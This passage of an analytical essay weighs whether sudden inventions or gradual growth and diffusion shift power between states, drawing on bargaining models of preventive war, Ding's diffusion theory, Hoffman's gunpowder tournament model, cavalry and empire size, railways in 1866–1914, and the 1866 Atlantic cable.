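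States have negotiated over their future strength. After the First World War, the United States announced that it would build a navy "second to none", and it had the money to overtake Britain. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers agreed to limit their fleets, which involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded by treaty in 1951, put French and German coal and steel under a common authority so that German industry could recover without an uncontrolled shift in military power. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than the record shows, because states often avoid a threatening build-up without signing anything.

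But bargaining over power can fail. One reason Chadefaux gives is that some capabilities can't be divided into small enough pieces. A state about to acquire its first nuclear weapon may have no concession to offer that would reassure its rival without leaving itself unsafe. A navy is easier to bargain over because it can be adjusted ship by ship. This gives some extra support to the view that sudden jumps matter more than gradual improvement, since a technology that suddenly makes a new kind of attack possible is likely to be hard to bargain away in parts.

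Economic growth causes a different difficulty because it is both a source of power and something states want for its own sake. China, for example, might not agree to grow more slowly just to reassure its neighbours. If the same territory provides both income and power in Chadefaux's model, war becomes possible again when the two states value the future differently and territory has a strong enough effect on who would win. The risk is greatest when the declining state is patient and the rising one is unwilling to sacrifice much now for later gains. Growth is the standard example of a gradual power shift, yet it may be harder to limit by treaty than a fleet of battleships, which counts against the idea that only jumps are hard to negotiate over.

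Other countries and domestic politics can also make it harder for a state to reassure a rival. A state that cuts its army to reassure one neighbour becomes weaker against all the others. In Japan, many right-wing politicians and army officers saw the London Naval Agreement as a betrayal, and in 1930 someone tried to assassinate Prime Minister Hamaguchi, whose government had signed it. Leaders also cannot guarantee that their successors will keep an agreement.

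### Hidden weapons programmes

Powell mostly treats the power shift as something that will happen whatever the two states do. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro consider a state that can choose to become stronger by investing in weapons that take time to build. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarises their argument. If the rival can see the investment, it can attack before the weapons are ready. The state knows this and does not start a programme that would provoke an attack, so the threat of preventive war stops the power shift without any fighting.

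On this view, war requires uncertainty about whether a state is arming. A state that expects to keep a weapons programme secret may try to finish a weapon before its rivals find out, and rivals who fear this may attack on ambiguous evidence. According to the summary on Monteiro's website, *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. A state's denials don't remove the uncertainty. Iran, for example, has insisted that its nuclear programme is peaceful, but it would say so whether or not it was seeking a weapon.

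Debs and Monteiro's argument implies that secrecy matters as much as speed. A large shift that everyone can watch may be safer than a moderate one that a state can hide, and some strategists fear preventive attacks on AI projects for similar reasons. But the argument applies to military investment, which a government can decide against. There is less reason to think a visible shift is safe when it comes from population or economic growth, which no government is likely to give up under threat.

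A declining state also has options other than doing nothing or going to war. Yoder, in *Hedging for Better Bets*, models a declining state that doesn't know whether the rising state's aims conflict with its own. In the model, limited containment can make the rising state's signals about its intentions more believable, so war is avoidable more often than theories of preventive war suggest. A slow shift probably gives the declining state more opportunity to use this strategy, because it has longer to watch how its rival behaves.

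### What the statistics can test

These ideas are hard to test statistically because preventive war depends on what leaders expect, and most data record only the power that states already have. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) builds a statistical model of future power and uses its predictions in place of leaders' expectations. In a pair of states, when one's expected future chance of winning a war goes up, the other becomes more likely to start a war against it.

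This supports the idea that an expected rise is dangerous, but it doesn't show that a sudden rise is more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. Testing that would require comparing pairs of states with the same expected total shift but different speeds. Even then, rapid shifts could look safer than they are. If Chadefaux or Debs and Monteiro are right, states often prevent the most dangerous shifts by negotiation or threat, so those shifts never appear in the data.

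### War risk and the final balance of power

Even a fully successful test would show only how sudden jumps affect the risk of war, and a jump can make war more likely without making the technology's owner more powerful in the end. In the example, the gradual rise leaves the rising state with at least 0.56 of the prize a year, and so does the sudden one if the two states avoid fighting. But if the declining state foresees the jump and attacks first, while *p* is still 0.4, it has a six-in-ten chance of winning. The most likely result is then that the rising state loses everything and its rival stays dominant.

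## The case for gradual improvement: growth, diffusion and organisation

The bargaining models take each state's chance of winning a war as given and show what happens when it changes. Gradualists care more about where that chance comes from. Their argument has three premises. First, lasting power depends on productive capacity, because a state that can make and pay for more ships and shells will usually outlast one that can't. Second, productive capacity compounds, so a small difference in growth, kept up for long enough, outweighs almost any single invention. Third, a new technology adds to capacity only once people use it widely, which takes decades. If all three are true, an invention's sudden arrival has little effect on the final ranking of states.

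### Uneven growth

The first premise is the main theme of historian Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). Kennedy found that, from 1500 onwards, the great powers' military strength tended to follow their relative economic strength, often after a long delay. The second premise is close to political scientist Robert Gilpin's argument in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). Gilpin reasoned that because states grow at different rates, the distribution of power slowly stops matching the borders and rules that the strongest states once set. A rising state then tries to change those rules when it expects to gain more than it loses by trying. He thought these gradual shifts had usually led to a major war.

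If two economies start out equal and one grows by 3 per cent a year and the other by 1 per cent, the first will be about 1.2 times as large as the second after ten years and (1.03/1.01)⁵⁰, or about 2.7, times as large after fifty. Now suppose that, at the start, an invention raises the slower economy's output by 20 per cent overnight but leaves its growth rate unchanged. Such a jump would be extraordinary for a national economy, yet the faster-growing economy would catch up in a little over nine years.

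Japan is a real case with nearly the same growth rates. David Kang gives the figures in a roundtable by Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Japan's economy grew from $4.7 trillion in 1990 to $6.2 trillion in 2019 after inflation, or just under 1 per cent a year. At 3 per cent it would have reached about $11 trillion. But Japan had grown much faster in earlier decades, and anyone who extended that trend would have badly overestimated its future power. Compounding only changes the ranking of states if the difference in growth lasts, so gradualists need to explain why some countries sustain faster growth.

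### Ding: using a technology matters more than inventing it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares three industrial revolutions. His central claim, according to Wellisz (2024) in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, is that the broad adoption of general-purpose technologies across many sectors drives long-run growth and decides which nations become prominent. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving for a long time, has uses across the whole economy, and works together with other advances. Ding argues against the *leading-sector* theory, in which a state rises by dominating a few new industries and profiting from its near-monopoly.

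In the first industrial revolution, Britain's advantage lay more in spreading machinery through many industries than in dominating any one of them. It had many mechanical and civil engineers, trade associations that connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, and mechanics' institutes that held evening classes.

In the second industrial revolution, Germany had the most celebrated chemists and a strong chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts. American manufacturers learned to cut parts so alike that workers could assemble them without filing each one to fit, and the method spread from one industry to another. He also thinks the United States applied basic chemical processes across more industries than Germany did.

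In the third case, Japan failed to overtake the United States. By the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other new industries, which, according to the leading-sector theory, should have put Japan on course to become the leading economy. But computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

Ding argues that the winners all had *skill infrastructure*, meaning education and training that gave many people the engineering knowledge needed to apply the new technology. In his account, a few brilliant inventors were not enough. He also tests the idea statistically on a wider set of countries, using data on software engineering training and the spread of computers.

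Timing is the other part of his evidence. A general-purpose technology takes a long time to raise productivity. Few American factories ran on electric motors before 1900, so electricity doesn't explain well an American rise that was already well under way. Machine tools fit the dates better. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom came in the following decade.

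These delays affect both of the worlds described at the start, the one where a capability arrives overnight and the one where it grows for twenty years. If firms need a generation to learn to use it, the overnight arrival changes little at first, and the states that train people well pull ahead in either world. The larger effect may even come sooner in the gradual world, because firms there have already spent twenty years practising on earlier versions.

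Many policy writers still put invention first. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Technological Pivot of History* is typical in tying global influence to the "mastery of disruptive technological innovation". But several of its examples, such as the shipyards of Japan and Korea and the drones that Turkey exports, fit Ding's argument better, because none of these countries invented the technology.

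### How well the three cases hold up

Daniel Drezner's main complaint in the roundtable is that the theory works only in hindsight. He argues that telling states to concentrate on general-purpose technologies is of little use unless someone can identify them in advance. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen have a similar worry about skill infrastructure, because Ding doesn't specify in advance which institutions count as good. The argument risks being circular if the evidence that institutions were good is that the technology spread.

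Ding replies that researchers can identify general-purpose technologies before their full effects appear. One method, by Sergio Petralia, finds the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and counts the technical fields they belong to. Ding concedes the point about the precise form of institutions, which has ranged from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but says that their function stayed the same. This only half answers the second objection, because a rival theorist could still say that the winner's institutions look suitable because it won.

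Kang doubts that Japan could ever have overtaken the United States, since its population was so much smaller, and he thinks political complacency explains its stagnation better than slow diffusion does. If he is right about population, Japan is a much weaker test, because it would have fallen short whichever theory was correct.

Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came close on both in the early 1990s, with 85 per cent of American output per head and 71 per cent of total American output. These figures can't both use the same prices, because a country with about half the American population and 85 per cent of its output per head would have only a little over 40 per cent of its total output. The 71 per cent presumably uses market exchange rates from a time when the yen was strong. So Japan was a serious challenger in efficiency, but Kang has a point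 about size. His point about complacency does less damage to Ding's argument, because failing to spread computers through the economy could be one way a complacent country stagnates.

Drezner also finds the book "devoid of politics", and Wei and Solingen point out that governments sometimes deliberately block a technology. Ding accepts that the politics needs more work and suggests that governments neglect diffusion partly because its benefits go to scattered groups, while subsidies for a leading industry have a few obvious winners. Wei and Solingen also ask whether geopolitical ambition or war might drive diffusion, which would reverse the causal order.

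They add that not every country that diffuses technology well becomes dominant. This matters for the gradualist argument because Ding's theory is mainly about productivity, which does not by itself make a country powerful. Military history offers better evidence of how countries turn productivity into power.

### Hoffman: guns that improved for centuries

Between 1500 and 1800, European armies became far better at using gunpowder. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Hoffman (2015) defines gunpowder technology broadly, including ships, fortresses, drill, supply and administration as well as weapons. He compares studying the weapons alone to studying computers while ignoring software.

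Hoffman's *Why Is It That Europeans Ended Up Conquering the Rest of the Globe?* (2006) measures military productivity using prices from England, France and Germany, along with physical measures. If the price of a gun falls relative to the cost of the labour and materials that go into it, producers have probably become more efficient. The best-known physical measure is the number of successful shots per infantryman. Hoffman estimates that it rose about tenfold in the French army between 1600 and 1750, from roughly 0.2 to 2 shots a minute, as flintlocks replaced matchlocks and bayonets allowed pikemen to carry guns. That is about 1.5 per cent a year, which would be unimpressive in a modern economy but was fast for the time, and it was sustained without any single invention as dramatic as the telegraph cable.

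Chinese, Ottoman and South Asian rulers also had gunpowder, so access to it can't explain Europe's lead. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, Hoffman attributes the lead to a particular kind of competition between rulers, a winner-take-all *tournament*, and says that competition in general can't explain it.

A simple version of the model has two rulers who can fight over a prize worth *V*. Each pays a fixed cost *b* to set up an army and a tax system, and then chooses how much military effort to buy. Effort costs *c*₁ a unit for the first ruler and *c*₂ for the second, who finds it harder to raise money and men. Each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort. If both fight, total effort comes to *V*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂), and the second ruler will take part only if

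*V* ≥ *b*(1 + *c*₂/*c*₁)².

If two rulers face equal costs, both will fight only if the prize is worth at least four times the fixed cost. If effort costs the second ruler twice as much, the prize has to be worth at least nine times the fixed cost. Evenly matched rulers competing for a valuable prize therefore fight often and spend heavily. Armies learn by fighting, so heavy spending leads to better weapons and methods. A dominant ruler faces fewer challengers and learns less. Hoffman thinks this describes China for long periods, and adds that many of China's enemies were mounted nomads, against whom early guns were of little use.

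The result was a slow accumulation of advantages with large political effects. Europe makes up about 8 per cent of the world's land outside Antarctica, but by Hoffman's figures Europeans controlled or had colonised 35 per cent by 1800. The Industrial Revolution had barely begun by then, even in Britain, so sudden industrial inventions can't explain those conquests. The share then rose to 84 per cent by 1914, in the age of steam gunboats and repeating rifles. Europeans added about 0.1 percentage points a year from 1500 to 1800, and more than 0.4 a year from 1800 to 1914. The figure for 1800 is uncertain, and Hoffman's recalculation gave a range of 36 to 51 per cent. Even at the top of that range, expansion was about twice as fast after 1800 as before. Gradual improvement was enough to start European conquest, and faster progress seems to have sped it up.

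### Why rivals can't simply copy

A sudden jump or a century of refinement gives a state a lasting lead only if other states cannot copy the new weapon at once. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) sets out *adoption-capacity theory*. He argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs both the money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains or fights. When money is the main obstacle, rich states adopt the innovation and poorer ones may look for allies who have it. But even a rich and experienced military may fail when the obstacle is organisation, because its officers have built their careers on the old methods.

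Horowitz applies the theory to terrorist groups as well as states. Suicide bombing costs little, but it is a disruptive change for an established group, so he expects older groups to adopt it more slowly. Critics writing for H-Diplo | ISSF object that age is a poor measure of flexibility and that he should have used a group's size. The objection is serious because the theory can predict little about a new weapon unless someone can measure organisational flexibility in advance.

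Adoption-capacity theory gives gradualists only partial support. It implies that an invention's effect on the balance of power depends on how much rivals have to spend and reorganise to adopt it, whether or not the invention was sudden. But an innovation that requires a lot of spending and reorganisation could give its first user the kind of long lead that the jump thesis depends on.

Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, suggest that copying is even harder. They argue that weapons have become exponentially more complex, so latecomers benefit less than they did a century ago from the "advantage of backwardness", the ability to catch up cheaply by using research that others have paid for. Scholars had generally assumed that latecomers enjoy this advantage. Imperial Germany could build battleships comparable to the British *Dreadnought*, but China was still struggling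 to match American fighter aircraft in 2018.

A single small fault can ruin a complex weapon. As the two explain in War on the Rocks, very minor imperfections can make an aircraft fail or leave it open to enemy countermeasures, and better radar has narrowed the margin for error. Stolen designs are of limited help, since engineers learn much of what they need through years of testing. In The Washington Post, they cite an estimate by the engineers of the F-117 stealth aircraft that the last 10 per cent of the work accounted for 40 per cent of the project's cost. They also describe China's failure, at that time, to make reliable and powerful jet engines for its most advanced fighters. China has since begun flying its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese engines, so the difficulty caused a long delay but did not stop China permanently.

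Skill accumulates slowly, so a latecomer can't quickly take the lead, which supports the gradualist view. But for the same reason, a state already in the lead could keep the benefits of a sudden advance for years. Britain's lead with the *Dreadnought* was brief, but a similar lead in a modern weapon might last much longer.

### A state may not survive to benefit from growth

Compounding growth helps a state catch up with a rival only if it is not conquered first. A state half the size of its rival, growing at 3 per cent a year while the rival grows at 1 per cent, needs about 35 years to catch up. If its risk of conquest is 2 per cent a year, it has only about an even chance of surviving that long. The risk may also rise as the smaller state grows because, on Powell's argument, the larger state has a reason to attack before the gap closes.

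The Aztecs and Incas ran out of time in this way. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 167 men and no native allies, surprised and crushed an Inca imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000. When the Incas rebelled four years later, 190 Spaniards in Cuzco, with some local help, held out for a year against more than 100,000. Disease and civil war had weakened the empire, but Hoffman argues that disease alone can't explain such victories. Japan had more time, and by 1914 it was the only non-European power besides the United States that would stand up to European armies and navies. It was still borrowing their technology.

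A gradualist can reply that Pizarro's advantage had built up slowly. His men depended most on lances, swords, horses and discipline, which Europeans had been improving since the Middle Ages. This is a fair answer to the claim that conquest requires a sudden invention. It is less convincing as an answer about politics, because the Incas encountered all of these improvements at once.

Gradualists have a stronger case when states are already in regular contact. Such states can watch and copy one another, so gaps as wide as the one between Spain and the Incas seldom open up. A great power can still collapse in weeks, as France did in 1940, but its conqueror then has to face the other powers. The Incas had no coalition to rescue them, whereas Germany went on to lose to one that could produce far more than it could, and France was independent again within five years.

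Ding's cases can't show how often conquest interrupts growth, because he studies economic competition among countries that lasted long enough to compete. His theory may be right about those countries but explain little about a state that loses a war early. The coalition argument also has a limit, because it requires some strong states to remain outside the conqueror's reach. If one advance let a state defeat or disarm every rival at once, no coalition could outproduce it.

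## Horses, railways and telegraphs: faster movement and faster messages

If the jump thesis is right, a technology's political effects should follow soon after it arrives, rather than taking decades as gradualists would expect. Horses, railways and telegraphs are good cases for checking this because each greatly increased how fast people or news could travel, and the effects happened long enough ago that we can date them.

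### Cavalry and the first huge empires

In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues asked why human societies became so large and complex. They used Seshat, a database of historical and archaeological evidence on 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BC and AD 1900. They measured each society's scale (its population, territory and largest settlement), the number of levels in its hierarchy and the sophistication of its government. They then tested which of 17 possible causes, including irrigation, trade, class division, religion and war, predicted a society's development a century later.

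After trying more than 100,000 combinations, they found that the strongest predictor of all three outcomes was a variable that combined iron-working with cavalry. Productive and long-established farming also helped to predict growth. Trade, irrigation and public works added little or nothing. For scale, the best equation was

*S*(next century) = −0.24 + 1.2*S* − 0.04*S*² + 0.10*A* + 0.00002*L* + 0.16*C*,

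plus a random error. *S* is scale, measured so that one extra unit means a tenfold increase in size. *A* is the farm yield in tons per hectare, *L* is the number of years since farming began, and *C* runs from 0 for a region with neither iron nor cavalry to 2 for a region with both.

When iron and cavalry arrive together, they add 0.32 to *S* over the next century, which roughly doubles a society's size. The gains then compound until the squared term stops them. With a yield of 1.5 tons and 4,000 years of farming, the equation implies that a society would be about eight times larger after four centuries and about twenty times larger eventually, though these figures are rough because the published coefficients are rounded. So even an overnight change in military technology would take centuries to have its full effect on the size of states.

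Turchin and colleagues date the arrival of iron and cavalry to around 1000 BC, and in each major region of Eurasia, empires of more than a million square kilometres followed cavalry by three or four centuries. The largest reached about three million square kilometres, and the maximum then stayed near that level for almost two thousand years, until gunpowder. This plateau is hard for gradualists to explain, because farming and administration continued to develop during it.

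How much the horse itself contributed is less clear. Iron tools also improved farming, and the main variable doesn't separate iron from horses. Turchin and colleagues favour the horse because the delay between iron and large empires varied much more from region to region than the delay between horses and large empires. They also cite the Americas. The Aztec capital had at least 150,000 people, but the Aztecs controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres, and their armies had to move everything on foot. The only very large empire in the Americas before Columbus was that of the Incas, who had llamas. This comparison is stronger evidence for the effect of better transport than for the effect of speed, since llamas carried loads but were not ridden into battle.

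Librado, Tressières and colleagues (2024) analysed 475 ancient horse genomes in *Widespread horse-based mobility arose around 2200 bce in Eurasia*. They conclude that breeders controlled the modern domestic line by about 2200 BC, when it began to replace almost every local population. People therefore had fast transport some 1,200 years before cavalry, which the Seshat researchers date to about 1000 BC. Chariots came before cavalry, and the states that used them were about ten times larger than earlier ones, though many of these states collapsed at the end of the Bronze Age. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, list the later stages: riding, light cavalry, nomadic riding, the hard saddle, armoured horsemen, stirrups and finally heavy cavalry. Most of these steps made riders more dangerous without making horses faster.

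The statistics can show that cavalry came before growth, but the data are at hundred-year intervals, so they can't distinguish a weapon that spread in five years from one that took eighty. Turchin and colleagues argue that large states can't have caused cavalry, because stateless people on the steppe invented it. But they also mention that China went to great lengths to obtain horses. A big, rich state could do this more easily than a small one, so size may have helped cavalry spread. There is also little independent confirmation. A recent review, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, counts eight quantitative studies of social complexity, and six of them use Seshat.

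### The stirrup and feudalism

The historian Lynn White Jr. made a much bolder claim about a single invention, the stirrup. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) he argued that the Franks adopted it in the eighth century and used it to fight in a new way, with the rider holding a lance firmly under his arm and striking with the whole weight of the horse. In his account, cavalry became the dominant arm, and society reorganised itself to support a class of mounted warriors because horses and armour were expensive. *Stirrup Thesis* (2022), on the website Medievalists.net, calls this a simplistic story that people want to believe because it explains so much.

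Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked the book in a joint review the year after it appeared. Sawyer accused White of "technical determinism", while Hilton criticised his parallel argument about farming. According to KPU's *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, the stirrup thesis survived until 1970, when D. A. Bullough and Bernard Bachrach published extensive evidence against it from original sources. As MIT OpenCourseWare (2016) summarises it, Bachrach's most damaging point was that the armies of Charles Martel, the Frankish ruler at the centre of White's story, made little use of the stirrup. The fighting style White described seems to have become common only around the end of the eleventh century, far too late to have caused a reorganisation in the eighth.

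White's mechanism has a problem too. He thought the Anglo-Saxons had stirrups but never grasped their military value, and he wrote that a new device opens a door without forcing anyone through it. If so, the stirrup can't explain why the Franks put it to military use and the Anglo-Saxons didn't. Stirrups still mattered, since they were one of the steps that led to heavy cavalry. But a story about a sudden invention can stay in print for decades even when the invention and its supposed effect are centuries apart.

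### Railways and armies of millions

Before railways, an army had to have its supplies carried or take food from the countryside. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they stayed put. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that railways removed this limit on the size of armies. They collected figures for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and compared the years in which those powers were at war.

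| Century | Average size of armed forces in wartime | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Onorato and colleagues first looked for breaks at particular dates, including 1789 and 1859. Many scholars think that the French Revolution, which began in 1789, created mass armies by inventing the nation in arms. In 1859, France made the first major military use of railways, in its Italian campaign. They found no significant change after 1789. After 1859, armies were about two million men larger on average, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. Both figures fell after 1970, which they attribute to cruise missiles and other precise long-range weapons, although they warn that few great-power wars took place after that date.

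The break in 1859 is less sharp than the comparison suggests, because it groups all the years from 1859 to 1969 and the two world wars account for most of the increase. As the table shows, the great powers mobilised 1.7 per cent of their people in the nineteenth century, only slightly more than the 1.6 per cent in the eighteenth. If railways made the mass army possible in 1859, governments did not make full use of that possibility until a world war more than fifty years later.

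A more direct test uses kilometres of track instead of dates. Countries with more railway mobilised more men, after allowing for population, income, political system and a general trend over time. Once Onorato and colleagues included track length and cruise missiles, the period after 1859 no longer had a significant separate effect. This is good evidence that railways mattered, but it suggests that armies grew with the network, which companies and governments extended year after year. It does not support the idea that the first railways produced a sudden change.

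Causation could also run the other way, if governments that wanted big armies built more track. In response, Onorato and colleagues cite research by Dan Bogart, who found that governments expecting war tended to nationalise their railways and influence where the lines ran but, with a few notable exceptions, did not build more track. Using literacy as a rough measure of nationalism, Onorato and colleagues also found no effect from nationalism alone, but it seemed to increase mobilisation where there were railways to move and feed willing soldiers.

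Conscription had to change as well. Most states had long allowed the middle classes and the rich to avoid service, often by paying for a substitute. Austria ended this in 1868, Russia in 1874, and Italy and France only in the first decade of the twentieth century. Prussia had introduced universal service in 1813, at least on paper, well before it had any railways.

### Prussia in 1866 and 1870

Geoffrey Herrera goes further in *Technology and International Transformation* (2006), arguing that railways changed the international system itself. They made it easier for states to interact over land and helped to make Germany the strongest power on the Continent. In his account, engineers, investors and governments in several countries developed the railway over decades, and rivalry between states influenced what they built, so it was not a shock from outside politics.

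The first steam railway between two cities, from Liverpool to Manchester, opened in 1830. The main example of railways' use in war is Prussia, which in 1866 used five lines to send nearly 200,000 men to the Austrian frontier in about three weeks. Austria had only one line to its main assembly area. Although Austria began to mobilise first, Prussia was ready sooner, and it won the war in seven weeks. The Prussian infantry's breech-loading rifle was also a large advantage, so we can't tell from this war how much railways mattered on their own.

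The war of 1870 is a better test of organisation, because France had a good railway network too. Prussia and its German allies got about 460,000 men to the frontier within eighteen days. The French sent regiments forward before their reservists and equipment had joined them, and many units arrived incomplete while men and supplies were still travelling around the network to reach them. The French infantry had the better rifle, but the Germans had better artillery. Germany's advantage was speed, which came from planning by the Prussian General Staff. The staff had studied railways for years and had learned from its mistakes in 1866.

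Martin van Creveld, in *Supplying War* (1977), doubts that railways did much more than deliver the troops. In both wars the armies soon left their railheads behind, trains full of supplies blocked the lines, and in 1870 the Germans fed themselves largely from the French countryside. If he is right, railways had not yet solved the problem that Onorato and colleagues think kept armies small. That would help explain why the largest armies appeared only in the twentieth century, when networks were denser and motor lorries could carry supplies beyond the railhead.

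### The timetables of 1914

By 1914 every continental power had a detailed plan for moving its army by train, and Germany's plan depended on speed. Most of the German army would go west to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia could finish its slower mobilisation. Once Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, each day of negotiation reduced Germany's head start. A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that these plans pushed Europe into a war that its leaders had not intended.

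The strongest evidence for Taylor comes from 1 August. Kaiser Wilhelm II believed for a few hours that Britain might keep France out of the war, and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. Yet Hermann von Staabs, a general who had run the army's railway section, later published a book arguing that the railways could have done it. The British offer turned out to be a misunderstanding, so Germany never tried the move.

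Marc Trachtenberg disputes the idea that leaders lost control. In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), he argues that they knew mobilisation would almost certainly mean war and ordered it anyway. On this reading, political decisions caused the war, while the timetables affected when it began and what choices the generals offered.

In the earlier example from Powell's model, patient states fight only if striking first, rather than second, raises their chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. On 31 July the French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his government that each day's delay in calling up reservists would mean losing 15 to 20 kilometres of territory. That was serious for France. A delay of two or three weeks might have lowered its chance of winning by 25 points, but it is hard to believe that a single day would have.

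Railways may have created more danger through a slower change. With French loans, Russia was building lines towards its western frontier and enlarging its army, and expected to finish around 1917. Its mobilisation would then have been almost as fast as Germany's, so the German plan would have stopped working. Moltke feared that Germany could not win a war after that. This is the kind of foreseeable shift in power that is dangerous in Powell's model, and it came from laying more track rather than from a new invention.

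### Cotton prices and the cable of 1866

The permanent Atlantic telegraph opened on 28 July 1866, whereas the arrival of railways in a country is hard to date. Almost ten years of failures had come before, and few people expected this attempt to succeed. *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender, 2018) used this surprise to measure how faster news affected the cotton trade. Cotton made up more than half of United States exports, and merchants bought it in New York without knowing what it would fetch in Liverpool.

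Steinwender collected prices, shipments and news arrivals from the *New York Times* and the *Liverpool Mercury* for 604 working days, covering the year before the cable and the year after. Before the cable, New York merchants traded on old news from Liverpool. At the end of September 1865, the Liverpool price rose by 12 per cent in two days. A steamer that reached New York on 2 October carried prices from 23 September. News of the rise arrived only on 9 October, when the New York price jumped and exports rose.

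| | Year before the cable | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of news from Liverpool | 10 working days | 1.3 working days |
| Average price gap, pence per pound | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Average daily exports to Liverpool, bales | 460 | 632 |

The average price gap fell by 35 per cent and its variance by 93 per cent. Exports rose by 37 per cent and also became more variable, because merchants could now respond to changes in demand. Steinwender estimates that the cable was worth as much as abolishing a tariff of about 7 per cent, and that it brought gains equal to 8 per cent of the value of American cotton exports.

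The American Civil War ended only three months before the data begin, and the cotton crop in those two years was still about half its pre-war size. But the results hold when Steinwender allows for cotton supply and shipping costs. Futures trading in cotton can't explain them either, since it developed a few years later.

Steinwender also compared the cable with faster ships, which bears directly on whether jumps matter more than small improvements. Even before 1866, the age of the news varied because weather made some steamers faster than others. Across the whole period, each extra day of delay raised the variance of the price gap by about 23 per cent. That estimate depends heavily on the cable's effect, so she ran another test that included both the delay and a separate effect for the period after the cable opened.

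In that test, each day of delay still adds about 0.15 to the logarithm of the variance. The cable cut the delay by almost nine days, which would account for about 1.3 of the total fall of 2.1. The remaining 0.8 is the cable's effect beyond the days it saved, and its margin of error is so wide that it could easily be zero. The effect of delay is itself only weakly significant. The results are therefore consistent with the cable having the same effect as a series of faster steamers would have had, if steamers could eventually have crossed in a day. Its effect was probably large because it saved so much time at once, and there is no clear sign of an extra effect from suddenness.

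### Diplomacy and imperial control

The cotton merchants on both sides of the Atlantic gained from the cable, so it did not obviously shift power from one country to the other. It is just as unclear whether the cable raised or lowered the risk of war. In June 1812 the United States declared war on Britain two days after the British government had announced that it would suspend its trade restrictions, a main American grievance. A cable might have prevented that war, although the Americans had other complaints. In November 1861 an American warship seized two Confederate envoys from a British mail steamer, the *Trent*, and Britain prepared to fight. Messages took about two weeks each way, and historians often credit the delay with giving both governments time to calm down.

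David Nickles, in *Under the Wire* (2003), thinks the telegraph generally gave governments less time to think in a crisis and weakened ambassadors, who previously had to make decisions without instructions. But ministers could still delay a reply if they wanted more time.

The telegraph had a clearer effect on empires. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), Daniel Headrick describes how communication between Britain and India sped up in two stages. In the 1830s a letter sent by sailing ship took five to eight months, and the monsoons meant the writer might wait two years for a reply. By the 1850s, steamers and railways had cut the journey to 30 to 45 days. In the 1870s a telegram could arrive in five hours and be answered the same day. Steamers and railways saved far more days than the telegraph, but only the telegraph let officials in London give orders while events were still happening.

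The Zulu War shows what could happen without a cable. In December 1878 Sir Bartle Frere, the British High Commissioner in southern Africa, gave the Zulu king an ultimatum that the king was bound to reject, although the cabinet in London wanted to avoid a war. No cable yet reached southern Africa, so ministers learned of Frere's actions weeks late. News of the British defeat at Isandlwana, on 22 January 1879, took about three weeks to reach London. A cable to Durban opened at the end of 1879 and made it harder for officials to act independently of London. But ministers still depended on officials abroad for information, and an official who wanted a war could describe events so as to make one seem necessary.

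Headrick's later book, *The Invisible Weapon* (1991), is about who owned the cables. In the early 1890s, British companies owned about two-thirds of the world's submarine cables and most of the ships that could lay and repair them. For years this mattered little to other governments, because the companies carried anyone's messages. It mattered in 1898, when British and French expeditions met at Fashoda on the upper Nile. The British commander could telegraph London through Egypt, but the French commander had no line of his own, so the French government first heard what had happened from the British. It mattered much more in August 1914, when Britain cut Germany's overseas cables within hours of declaring war. Germany then had to send many messages by radio or through neutral countries, which allowed the British to intercept them.

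### How long the effects took

| Technology | Effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cavalry, around 1000 BC | Empires of over a million square kilometres | 300 to 400 years |
| Steam railway between cities, 1830 | Prussia's rapid deployments of 1866 and 1870 | 36 to 40 years |
| Steam railway between cities, 1830 | Armies of many millions | More than 80 years |
| Permanent Atlantic cable, 1866 | Closer cotton prices and more trade | Almost immediate |
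| Permanent Atlantic cable, 1866 | Britain's isolation of Germany from the cable network | 48 years |

Only the cotton market changed as soon as the new technology arrived. It could change that quickly because land telegraphs already connected the ports with the cotton districts, the exchanges had newsrooms, and merchants had ships and credit. The cable filled the last gap in a network that others had spent twenty years building. *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry* traces the discoveries needed for the telegraph itself back to the sixteenth century and concludes that no single person can take credit for it.

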